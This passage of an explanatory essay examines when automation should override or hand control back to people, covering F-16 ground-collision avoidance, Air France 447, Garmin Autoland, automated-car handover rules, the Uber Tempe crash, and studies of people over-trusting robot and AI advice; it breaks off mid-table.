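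Because the system waits until the last usable moment, it usually acts only when the pilot has made a mistake or passed out. An alert pilot with a plan to avoid the ground would normally have begun it by then. It would be reasonable to doubt a system that took control ten seconds before a possible crash, because the pilot might still have a plan.

### The cost of a 0.3-second override

Pilots insisted on having the final say over their aircraft, so the test team at first let them override the recovery at any time. The team changed its mind after testing this. Mark Skoog, the Air Force's test director, said that a 0.3-second override could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet, and that even a slight movement of the stick in the wrong direction could take it below its minimum height.

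*Ground Collision Avoidance System* puts the rate of descent in the unconscious-pilot test at about 900 feet a second. At that rate, a delay of 0.3 seconds costs 270 feet. The recovery in that test cleared its minimum height by 280 feet, so the delay would have used up nearly all of the margin. (The 900 feet a second is probably the speed along the flight path. At the 730 feet a second calculated above, the delay costs about 220 feet.)

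The team therefore blocked the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during a recovery, so the pilot could not tilt the wings or swing the nose sideways. The pilot could still pull harder, up to the point where the wing would stall. Pressing a paddle switch on the control stick or pushing with 19 pounds of force ended the recovery.

It makes sense to treat rolling and pulling differently, because an extra pull usually helps the aircraft climb, while a roll tilts the wing's lift away from the vertical. At a bank of 30°, a 5g pull provides only 4.3g upwards. A disoriented pilot might well try to roll back to what felt like level flight, and the lock stops that.

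This partial lock-out does not prevent every premature override. A confused pilot can press the paddle as easily as a well-informed one, and 19 pounds is far less than the 80 pounds needed to overcome the stick pusher on the Colgan aircraft. But the lock does stop a pilot from cancelling the recovery by rolling out of it on reflex, and a pilot who knows the map is wrong can still stop the recovery quickly.

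The Air Force began using Auto GCAS on its F-16s in 2014, after further development. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries for one test programme before then. The main design survived, though some details changed:

| | 1998 test aircraft | F-16s in service |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The predicted recovery would go below a minimum height chosen by the pilot | The predicted path touches a terrain profile, with height buffers that engineers have since adjusted |
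| Recovery | Roll to wings-level, then a 5g pull | Roll to upright, then a nominal 5g pull |
| Advance cue | Two arrowheads that close together, normally for 5 seconds | Closing arrowheads |
| Recovery on request | Pilot squeezes the gun trigger | A separate pilot-activated recovery function |
| Override | Roll and yaw locked, extra pull allowed, paddle switch or 19-pound push | Pilots can turn the system off, and two have assisted a recovery in progress |

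Production aircraft may not have kept exactly the same lock as in the 1998 tests. Futurism quotes the Air Force Safety Center on two pilots who passed out, woke during the pull-up and helped with it, which suggests that the aircraft still accepts an extra pull from the pilot. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes changes made since 2010 to the predictions, recoveries, height buffers and pilot displays, partly to reduce nuisance activations.

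### What test pilots thought

Pilots met automatic ground-collision avoidance with "fierce resistance", according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of ASASI slides on accidents and automation. To find out what changed their minds, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied 15 test pilots who had flown with the system (*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*). The researchers gave the pilots an online questionnaire, then interviewed them for about 20 to 60 minutes each and looked for common themes in the interviews.

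The system raised the pilots' trust most by avoiding false alarms. They also trusted it because it had worked in tests, because its roll and pull matched what they had learned to do themselves, and because they respected the engineers. Eleven pilots graphed how their trust had changed. They tended to trust the system less than its abilities deserved at first, and only slightly less by the end.

Rumours lowered pilots' trust in Auto GCAS. Some had heard that it did not work because an F-16 had crashed, but that aircraft did not have the system. Several pilots thought it would benefit their colleagues but that they were too good to need it themselves. This attitude could lead a pilot to switch it off, and it is especially unhelpful because even an excellent pilot can pass out.

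The opposite problem was overconfidence. Three of the 15 pilots said that having the system would change how they flew, and one said he had flown lower more comfortably with it. The pilots also disagreed about the arrowheads, which appear on the transparent display in front of them and meet when the recovery begins. The arrowheads show pilots when the recovery is about to begin and give them a chance to pull up first, but pilots could also use them to judge how low they can fly.

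If pilots deliberately flew until the arrowheads nearly met, an activation would no longer be good evidence that the pilot had lost track of the ground, which would weaken the reasoning behind the lock-out. The system would also become the main protection on those flights, although its designers meant it to be a last resort.

Koltai and colleagues interviewed fifteen people who had worked on the programme, so their findings are a poor guide to how other pilots would react. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may have favoured the system and that interviews cannot show what caused the change in trust.

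### What operational pilots thought

A larger study followed F-16 pilots in ordinary service from 2015 to 2018. The psychologist Joseph Lyons summarised it in his slides *Trust Research in AFRL* (2021).

| Year | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
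| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high among all | About 34% |

(The activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced an activation.)

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors made them unsure of it. Some units flew with it off, and pilots also turned it off for formation flights, presumably because a sudden roll and pull beside another aircraft could cause a collision. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found from that year's interviews that pilots often blamed hardware for the faults, which may have kept the faults from discrediting the basic idea.

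Skoog described a faster change to the pilots' association AOPA, whose *Automation saves another pilot* quotes him on "a complete reversal in pilot opinion" within weeks of the system's introduction. The surveys are better evidence because they covered pilots at many bases and recorded doubts that a few grateful survivors would not have expressed.

Stories spread quickly about pilots the system had saved. Lyons considers the video of one student's recovery the tipping point. Pilots also began to use the recovery-on-request function in training, so they could feel the manoeuvre without diving at the ground. In the second year, a new kind of nuisance activation worried them, but by the third they understood it and knew a fix was coming.

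Several things improved at once, so the study cannot separate their effects. The researchers also gave their findings to the engineers, who used them to improve the system, so part of the rise in trust was a response to those improvements. The number of people surveyed fell by almost half, and if sceptics were more likely to stop answering, the rise would look larger than it was.

### Counting the saves

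AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, but gives no end date for the count. One recovery saved both a student and an instructor, which presumably explains the extra pilot.

In a typical case reported by Fighter Sweep, a student passed out at 17,000 feet during a practice dogfight, with the engine at full power. Some saves are harder to judge. Two pilots woke during the automatic pull-up and helped fly it, but the Air Force Safety Center concluded that they would have acted too late without the system. No crash happened to confirm this, but the speed, height and dive angle make the conclusion fairly reliable.

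Some pilots who pass out wake in time to avoid a crash. According to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a Taiwanese F-16 pilot whose aircraft did not have Auto GCAS passed out in December 2025 and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before his wingman's radio calls woke him.

Several fatal crashes involved aircraft without the system. One in 2001 killed the test pilot Aaron George and the photographer Judson Brohmer. Air Force Reserve Command quotes a squadron commander who thought an automatic recovery could have saved them. Taiwan lost one pilot in 2018, when his aircraft hit a mountain, and one each in 2020 and 2022, after they passed out.

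Auto GCAS might not have helped in the next Taiwanese accident. On 6 January 2026, Captain Hsin Po-yi disappeared off the east coast during a night flight. According to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*, he reported that his mission computer had failed and that he could not see his flight path or height, then said he was ejecting. Taiwan had left Auto GCAS out of the aircraft's upgrade because the aircraft's older, analogue flight controls made it difficult to install. Former F-16 instructor Huang Yang-te, quoted by NOWnews, points out that Auto GCAS takes data from the mission computer and would have failed with it. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that the Americans released new flight-control software for Taiwan's aircraft in July and that testing was still under way in October.

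The system is also designed to be inactive at times. On the 1998 aircraft, it went into standby when the pilot lowered the landing gear, opened the refuelling door or selected the alternate flaps. It would not have protected a pilot who flew into the ground on final approach with the landing gear down.

AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of controlled flight into terrain. Such accidents cause 75% of F-16 fatalities, so by that estimate the system could prevent about 74% of all F-16 fatalities. But that figure is based on the kinds of accident the designers studied, and it holds only if the aircraft has a working system that the pilot has left on.

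A count of saves cannot confirm the 98% without the number of crashes in aircraft that had the system, including those in which it was off or the pilot stopped the recovery. The count also leaves out unnecessary activations and any accidents caused by pilots flying lower because they felt protected. Still, those 12 pilots are very probably alive because of Auto GCAS, which is a strong argument for installing it.

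### Tasks without a last moment

The design should work on other aircraft that face the same danger. Niedober and colleagues found that the 1.5-second criterion holds for all aircraft, because the calculation accounts for each type's ability to manoeuvre by using its own recovery. The F-35 has had Auto GCAS since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin installing it on two more types.

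It is much less clear whether the design can work for other tasks. Intervening at the last moment requires a gap between when a competent person would act and the deadline after which acting is useless. The machine's uncertainty about that deadline has to be smaller than the gap. Otherwise, the designer has to choose between interrupting people who would have acted in time and intervening too late to help the rest.

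For the F-16, the gap is 1.5 seconds, and the uncertainty is small because the terrain is fixed and engineers know how the aircraft turns. TCAS on airliners has to predict what another crew will do, so it issues commands earlier, when the crews may still have a good plan.

Waiting until the last moment to intervene also works only if the delay does no harm. An F-16 that avoids a hill with a second to spare is no worse off than one that pulled up earlier. At Grenfell Tower, the stairs gradually became more dangerous, and residents lost their chance of escape at different times. An automatic evacuation order timed to the last moment for the average resident would have come too late for those who were slower or higher up.

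The protective action must also rarely do harm when nobody needs it. A pull-up usually takes a fighter into empty sky, but pilots turned the system off in formation, where another aircraft might be in the way. A car that swerves around a pedestrian may hit a cyclist. In a road study where an experimenter secretly played the part of an automated car, most drivers did not intervene when it swerved around a hazard that appeared suddenly. *Do you trust me?*, the paper on the study, interprets this as a sign of trust, but the drivers were not asked, and some may have been too surprised to act. Their inaction also does not show that the swerve was the right choice.

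Some automation has no single moment of intervention. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) examines tactical autopilots that fly the aircraft while the pilot divides attention between the autopilot and the rest of the fight. An Auto GCAS could still stop such an aircraft from hitting the ground, but it could not alert the pilot when the autopilot had begun a poor attack, because skilled pilots may disagree about when an attack has gone wrong, and test flights cannot measure the last moment to abandon an attack as precisely as the last moment to pull up.

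## Handing control between machine and person: Air France 447, automatic landing and automated cars

When Auto GCAS finishes a recovery, the F-16 pilot gets back an aircraft that is already climbing away from the ground. Other automation hands over control because it can no longer do the job, so the person takes over just when the situation is hardest to understand. The outcome depends on how much warning the person gets and what the machine does if nobody responds.

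### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The French BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the next few minutes.

The aircraft measured its airspeed with pitot tubes, which face forward and sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked them, and the measured speeds no longer agreed. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control, and the flight controls switched to a backup mode without the usual protection against stalling. Without warning, the pilots had to fly by hand with false speeds on their displays.

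| Time | Aircraft and crew | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects, and the pilot flying says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up | Sounds briefly, twice |
| 2:10:16 | The other pilot says they have lost the speeds | Silent |
| 2:10:36 | The left speed display is right again, at 223 knots, as the aircraft climbs past about 37,000 feet | Silent |
| 2:10:51 | The pilot flying applies full thrust and pulls the nose up again | Starts to sound continuously |
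| About 2:11:45 | The captain is back, and the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | Stops |
| About 2:12:17 | The pilot flying lowers the nose | Returns |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board | |

The crew needed to do very little at 2:10:05. The aircraft had been cruising steadily with its nose about 2.5° up, and it would have kept flying safely at roughly that angle and the same power. The speed on the left display was wrong for only 29 seconds. But the pilot flying raised the nose to 11° within about ten seconds, and the aircraft lost about 50 knots as it climbed.

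The other pilot saw that they were climbing and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose partway, and for a moment the aircraft was nearly under control. Then the continuous stall warning began and he pulled back on the stick again. As on the Colgan flight, the stalled wing could recover only if the nose came down, but this aircraft had about 38,000 feet in which to do it.

The BEA's list of causes of the accident includes the crew's failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. Both copilots had done a simulator exercise on flying with questionable airspeed within the previous year, so AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* goes too far in saying that neither had training in it. But they lacked practice in using the procedure and flying by hand at high altitude, where the margin between cruising speed and a stall is narrower and the controls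 respond differently.

### The alarm that came back when the nose went down

The stall warning stopped at about 2:11:45, after 54 seconds, although the stall had become much worse. In the last recorded moment, the aircraft was dropping at 10,912 feet a minute (about 108 knots) and moving forward at 107 knots, so it was descending at about 45° with its nose 16° above the horizon. Ignoring the wind, the air was therefore meeting the wing at about 61°.

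The air was coming from so far below that it did not blow straight into the pitot tubes, so the measured speed fell far below the true speed. When the measured speed is under 60 knots, the aircraft's computers treat the angle-of-attack reading as invalid. The stall warning depends on that reading, so the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the reading became valid again. It still showed a deep stall, so the warning sounded again.

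| | Nose held up | Nose lowered |
|---|---|---|
| True state of the wing | Deeply stalled | Still stalled, but less deeply |
| Measured speed | Below 60 knots | Above 60 knots |
| Angle-of-attack reading | Invalid | Valid, and above 35° |
| Stall warning | Silent | Sounding |

A pilot who trusted the alarm would have thought that lowering the nose caused the stall and raising it ended the stall. Counterintuitive protective actions usually look dangerous because of what a person already believes, but here the warning system itself gave false evidence against the right action.

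The false evidence may have helped prolong the stall, but it cannot explain how the stall began, because the pilot had kept pulling back during 54 seconds of correct warning. He first pushed the nose down when the aircraft was probably still above 25,000 feet. A sustained push might have saved it, but the warning came back and he did not keep pushing. The recordings cannot show whether he stopped because of the warning. By then the captain had returned and the pilots were saying they had no valid displays, so they may not have been judging their actions by the alarm.

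Designers set the 60-knot limit because the small vanes that measure the angle of attack need a steady flow of air, and on the ground they can point anywhere. But the computers treated a missing reading in flight like a safe one. If the reading disappears during a stall, the warning could instead continue until a valid reading shows that the stall is over. This would sometimes prolong a false alarm, though an airliner in flight with a true speed under 60 knots is in serious trouble anyway. According to FLYING's *The final chapter*, the BEA recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low airspeeds.

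### A conscious crew and an automatic landing

On 20 December 2025, control passed from pilots to machine when Garmin's Autoland landed a Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engined turboprop, at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Autoland is an emergency system for small aircraft that chooses an airport, flies there and lands without a pilot's help. It is meant mainly for when a pilot has collapsed, but AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that neither of the two pilots on board was incapacitated.

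The aircraft had left Aspen without passengers. Its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, described "a rapid, uncommanded loss of pressurization" in a statement quoted in General Aviation News' *King Air lands itself at KBJC* (2025). According to FLYING's *Garmin Autoland passes first real world test*, the company's chief executive said Autoland turned on automatically when the cabin's air became too thin. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that the pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system on. The operator said the pilots were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned, and that they left it on because of cloud, mountains, icing and the unexplained loss of pressure.

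Early reports had suggested that the crew was incapacitated. The Federal Aviation Administration at first said only that the pilot had lost communication with controllers and that the system had activated, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025). US authorities were still reviewing the event a week later, according to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland lands plane but pilots were not incapacitated* (2025). The account of what the pilots decided therefore comes from their employer, which also praised their "exceptional judgment".

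If that account is right, the pilots had good reasons to defer to the machine. Thin air impairs judgement, often without the person noticing, so a pilot who feels fine after a loss of pressure has less reason than usual to trust that feeling. The pilots also had several minutes to watch the system work and could have disconnected it at any point. Letting the system fly while the pilots can still disconnect it is useful when nobody knows how well the crew is thinking, because the aircraft would have landed even if they had passed out. Two pilots on oxygen could probably have landed by hand, though, so the safe landing does not show that Autoland was the better choice.

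### The transition demand in automated cars

An automated car can use a similar arrangement because, unlike an aircraft, it can stop. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for cars that keep themselves in lane on roads without pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming traffic. The original version limited these cars to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but a car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

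While the system is on, it does the driving and the driver can do something else. When it needs the driver back, it issues a transition demand, a request to take over with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It also switches off any film or game on the car's own screens. The handover then runs to a timetable:

1. The car keeps driving itself during the demand.
2. After 4 seconds at most, the warnings become stronger and include a vibration or similar physical cue.
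3. If the driver has still not responded, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand started.
4. The car turns on its hazard lights and comes to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

Before a planned event, such as the end of the permitted stretch of motorway, the car must issue the demand early enough to finish this sequence before reaching that point. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 160 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², so the demand must start more than half a kilometre ahead. For an unplanned event, such as missing lane markings, the demand must come as soon as the system detects it. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping immediately.

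The timetable assumes that the driver is awake and in the seat. The car must therefore monitor the driver for signs such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls. If it cannot confirm at least two such signs within 30 seconds, it warns the driver. It issues a transition demand no more than 15 seconds later.

A sudden obstacle leaves no time to hand control to the driver. If avoiding a collision needs braking harder than 5 m/s², the regulation requires the car to carry out an emergency manoeuvre itself, without a handover.

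### When the driver's hands count

A driver may also take over without being asked, so the car has to distinguish a deliberate override from a knee against the wheel. Under the regulation, steering overrides the system when it passes a "reasonable threshold" of force and duration, which the manufacturer chooses and justifies to the testing authority. The threshold must vary with the driver's attentiveness, judged for example by whether they are looking at the road. Presumably an attentive driver can take over with a lighter touch than one who has just woken up.

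A driver who brakes harder than the car is braking always overrides its control of speed, but the system switches off entirely only if the driver is also holding the steering wheel. If the driver brakes this hard while holding a phone in both hands, the car slows and issues a transition demand but keeps steering. This avoids a moment when neither the driver nor the car is steering.

The regulation's introduction says that the driver can override the system at any time, but its detailed clauses let the car reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. They also let the car delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre. Suppressing the driver's input resembles the lock on an F-16 pilot's roll inputs, but it is riskier on a road because the car has to recognise moving objects. A car that wrongly detects a vehicle in the next lane could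 block a swerve that the driver was right to make.

### How long drivers take

Ten seconds is long compared with the takeover times in most experiments. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues, covered 129 studies. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45, and the averages under different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or tablet or looking away from the road. They were faster in urgent situations, after a sound or vibration, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment.

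That spread is between averages, so individual drivers vary more. Suppose, with invented figures, that drivers take 3 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 2, and that their times follow the lopsided (lognormal) curve typical of reaction times. About 45% would need more than 2.7 seconds, 13% more than 5, and 1% more than 10. A car designed around the average driver would give nearly half of the others too little time. Most of the experiments also used simulators, with volunteers who knew they were being studied and had not already spent hours on the road.

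Takeover time usually runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or pedals. It does not show whether the driver understands what is happening, because a driver can grab the wheel before working that out. The Air France pilot would score very well on this measure, since he took the controls almost immediately. In a 2013 simulator study by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers had either 5 or 7 seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with 5 seconds acted sooner, but their decisions were generally worse. In a 2014 study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily again.

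### The global rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Countries belong to two different treaties on vehicle standards, so the forum adopted matching texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*.

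Regulation 157 relies on fixed numbers such as the 4 and 10 seconds. The new rules depend more on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that the system is safe, and on monitoring cars after they are sold, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This suits rules that must cover both a driverless taxi, which has nobody to hand over to, and a private car that still needs its owner to drive on some roads. It also lets the manufacturer decide more about how the handover works.

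In late September and early October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed stricter rules for handing control from an automated car to its driver, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The car would reduce its control gradually as the driver took over, and could take control back if the driver was not managing safely. If the driver was still not properly engaged when time ran out, the car would cancel the handover and bring itself to a safe state. Drivers would have to show that they could respond appropriately, which is closer to a test of how well they take over than timing their first touch of the wheel.

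These were only proposals in early October. A gradual handover could also confuse a driver, who may feel the car resisting and not know how much of the steering they control, much as the Lion Air first officer seems not to have known how much trimming he had taken over.

### The crash in Tempe

Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, had no transition demand. On the night of 18 March 2018, it was driving itself at about 45 mph with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The NTSB published its findings in 2019.

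| Seconds before impact | What the car's system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other" again and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised the danger and began a one-second wait |
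| 0.2 | The wait ended, the car began to slow, and an alarm sounded |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel |

The system detected Herzberg in plenty of time but failed to predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement and treated her as a newly detected object. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The car was about 170 feet away 2.6 seconds before impact, and firm braking at 5 m/s² would have stopped it in about 135 feet.

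Uber had added the one-second wait to prevent nuisance activations. During that second, the system checked whether the danger was real, and the operator could intervene. If even the hardest braking the system allowed could no longer prevent a collision after the wait, the system slowed the car gently and sounded an alarm instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. The car was about 75 feet from Herzberg 1.2 seconds before impact. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the speed at impact to under 20 mph, ignoring the short time brakes take to build up force, and she would have been much more likely to survive.

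Auto GCAS also waits, but only while a full recovery can still clear the ground. Uber's system began its delay when the danger was already close, and the delay lasted one second however little time was left. This could be safe only if the operator was watching the road and ready to brake without an alarm.

The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, which was less than a tenth of the average takeover time in the meta-analysis. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak supervision of its operators and inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

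Uber had also removed two safeguards. It had originally put two people in each car but cut this to one the previous autumn. It also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the test system was driving, so that the two systems would not interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking active, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

Cars on sale today create a milder form of the same problem when they steer themselves but require the driver to supervise. The European Transport Safety Council argues in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that drivers grow less attentive as such systems improve, and then have a split second to intervene. The council campaigns for stricter rules, but its description fits the Tempe crash well. When a system rarely needs help, its supervisor can go hours without intervening and may conclude that watching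 is unnecessary.

### Matching the handover to the decision window

| Type | If the person does nothing | Where it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt handover | Nobody is fully in control | The person is already attentive, and holding steady is safe for a while | A startled person acts before understanding |
| Timed handover | The machine carries on, then stops or lands | A decision window of 10 seconds or more | The machine cannot carry on for that long |
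| No handover | The machine finishes the action | A window of a few seconds, or a person who may be unable to respond | The machine is wrong and the person cannot stop it |

When less than about 3 seconds remain, a typical driver who has been reading will barely have touched the controls. Handing over control would only shift the blame to the driver, so the car should brake. With between 3 and 10 seconds, many drivers will respond in time but some of them will respond badly, so the car should start slowing at once, which also gives the driver more time, and let the driver join in. With more than 10 seconds, a timed handover gives most drivers a fair chance, though Merat's finding suggests that the car should keep helping for a while after they take the wheel.

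These limits come from cars and do not carry over directly to aircraft. The abrupt handover on the Air France flight failed because the first few seconds of bad handling turned a harmless fault into a stall, even though the crew had minutes before they hit the sea, which should have been enough time. The relevant window is therefore the time until the person's likely first mistake becomes hard to undo, which can be much shorter than the time until the original fault does any harm.

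An airliner that loses its airspeed readings cannot pull over as a car can, but it still has readings for its nose angle and engine power. A system that held both steady and kept the wings level could have flown the aircraft through the 29 seconds when the left airspeed display was wrong, and shown the pilots what it was doing. It would have needed a safeguard against holding the wrong angle for too long. It would also have let the pilots take over, as the King Air's system did, once they had worked out what was wrong.

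## Experiments on following a machine's advice in an emergency

The King Air pilots watched Autoland work for several minutes before trusting it to land. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) found that volunteers would trust a machine with a worse record. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, they had people interact with a guide robot during an ordinary task, then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot in the emergency, though half had just seen it navigate badly.

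Although all 26 people followed the machine's advice, others might still refuse. If one person in ten would normally refuse, a sample of 26 would contain no refusers about 6% of the time.

The researchers then tried other kinds of failure on smaller groups. In one follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in, though that does not mean most went into the dark room. Robinette told R&D World that, across all conditions, 37 of 42 people followed the robot, 2 waited beside it for more instructions and 3 left by the marked emergency exit. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, so 11 of the 16 people in the follow-ups did. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the only way the researchers found to stop people following the robot was to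 have it make mistakes during the emergency itself.

The participants may not have thought they were in danger. The researchers suggested that some may have known the fire was fake, followed the robot out of politeness, or assumed that the experiment required it. They also thought the robot might have become an "authority figure" under time pressure, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, explains that a better test is hard to run because people know they have signed up for an experiment, an ethics board will not allow real danger, and word soon gets round a university that the alarm is fake.

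Wagner's group later set off a smoke alarm without warning while people were taking part in another robot experiment. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports that the robot offered to lead participants to a distant, less familiar exit, and that about 95% followed. In all, 112 people took part. The surprise makes it less likely that they were playing along, though they may still have assumed that the robot was part of the experiment.

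Much of this does not count as overreliance, because the robot's earlier mistakes were weak evidence that it was wrong about the exit. A robot that goes the wrong way to a meeting room may still give correct directions to an exit. The people who followed the robot towards the dark room are a clearer case of overreliance, because they could see that its directions were bad.

### A robot against a crowd

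People obey the robot much less in other versions of the same test. In a virtual evacuation that Wagner describes, a robot guided people to a meeting room, either correctly or with mistakes. When an emergency began, the robot offered them an exit to the right. In some runs they also saw a crowd running to the left. One kind of robot led people all the way to the exit, and the other directed them to the next robot along the route.

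| What the person had seen | Followed a robot that led them all the way | Followed robots that pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake | 60% | 19% |
| Crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | under 12% | 3% |

For the robot that led the way, the earlier mistake alone reduced the share of people who followed by 15 percentage points, and the crowd alone reduced it by 30. If the two effects had added up, 30% of people would still have followed after seeing both. Perhaps people can explain away one bad sign, since a single mistake may be a glitch and a crowd may be running after its own leader, but find it harder to explain away two.

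These people were sitting at computers, where a wrong choice could not hurt them. That may be why an earlier mistake mattered to them but not to the volunteers in the smoke. Wagner says attempts to confirm his group's simulations with physical robots have had mixed results, so nobody knows which behaviour is closer to what people would do in a real fire.

### Random advice on drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), the stakes were grave but imaginary: participants decided whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight grey pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four marked as enemies and four as civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to recall whether it showed an enemy or an ally. After the participant answered, a robot gave its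 opinion. The participant could then change the answer before firing or withdrawing. The robot disagreed at random in half the rounds.

When the machine disagreed with them, the 135 people in the laboratory version of the experiment changed their answers 58.3% of the time, and the 423 people in an online version did so 67.3% of the time. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online.

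Some of the random advice was right by chance. If people's first answers were as accurate in these rounds as they were overall, the laboratory figures imply that people accepted about 72% of the right corrections and 53% of the wrong ones. This split is rough, because the online figures do not fit the same calculation. The robot's appearance made little difference. A plain machine that gave its view in a text box changed people's answers 65.1% of the time.

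Holbrook and colleagues argue that participants could have inferred that a robot which disagreed half the time was faulty. That seems too much to expect of them. Someone who expects to be right 55% of the time should expect an adviser who is right 90% of the time to disagree in 0.55 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 46% of rounds, or between five and six of the 12, so six disagreements would look normal. The robot had said it could be wrong, but nobody told the participants how often, or whether any of their answers had been correct.

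They also used the evidence they had, and tended to give up the answers they were less sure of. On a scale from 0 to 100, people in the laboratory had rated their confidence at about 49 for answers they later abandoned and about 66 for answers they kept when the robot disagreed. Their mistake was thinking the robot was good at the task. Participants in the online version rated its ability well above their own.

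UC Merced's *Study* (2024) quotes Holbrook as recommending "a healthy skepticism about AI". That is correct when the advice is random, but general skepticism would do harm if the adviser were good. A person who is right 72% of the time and ignores an adviser who is right 90% of the time gives up 18 percentage points of accuracy.

### Nurses and pilots

Testing people with both good and bad advice shows what they would lose by doubting the advice. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a test of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant looked at the vital signs and laboratory results of 10 patients and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an algorithm's estimate of the chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, notes that picked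 out relevant data, both, or neither.

Accurate estimates improved participants' performance by 50 to 60%. The most inaccurate ones made it worse by over 100%, which presumably means that participants became more worried about stable patients than about those in danger. The notes had very little influence, even when they did not support the estimate. Participants gave ratings instead of accepting or rejecting the advice, so there is no acceptance rate. Nearly all were students, who may have been less confident than experienced nurses in their own reading of a patient.

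Experience did not protect airline pilots either. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zhang, Feger and colleagues had 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator choose where to land when they could not continue as planned. Each group of eight pilots used a different version of a planning tool. One only displayed information about the airports, one recommended up to three of them, one gave hints throughout the flight about possible problems, and one combined the hints with recommendations.

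After an engine failure, the tool recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a good choice. All 16 pilots who saw the recommendation chose that airport, as did 14 of the 16 who did not see it. In another scenario, the pilots' destination, Hamburg, had closed, and the tool recommended Hanover without accounting for the other Hamburg flights that would also be heading there.

| Version of the tool | Chose Hanover without considering the traffic |
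|---|---|
| Information only | 1 of 8 |
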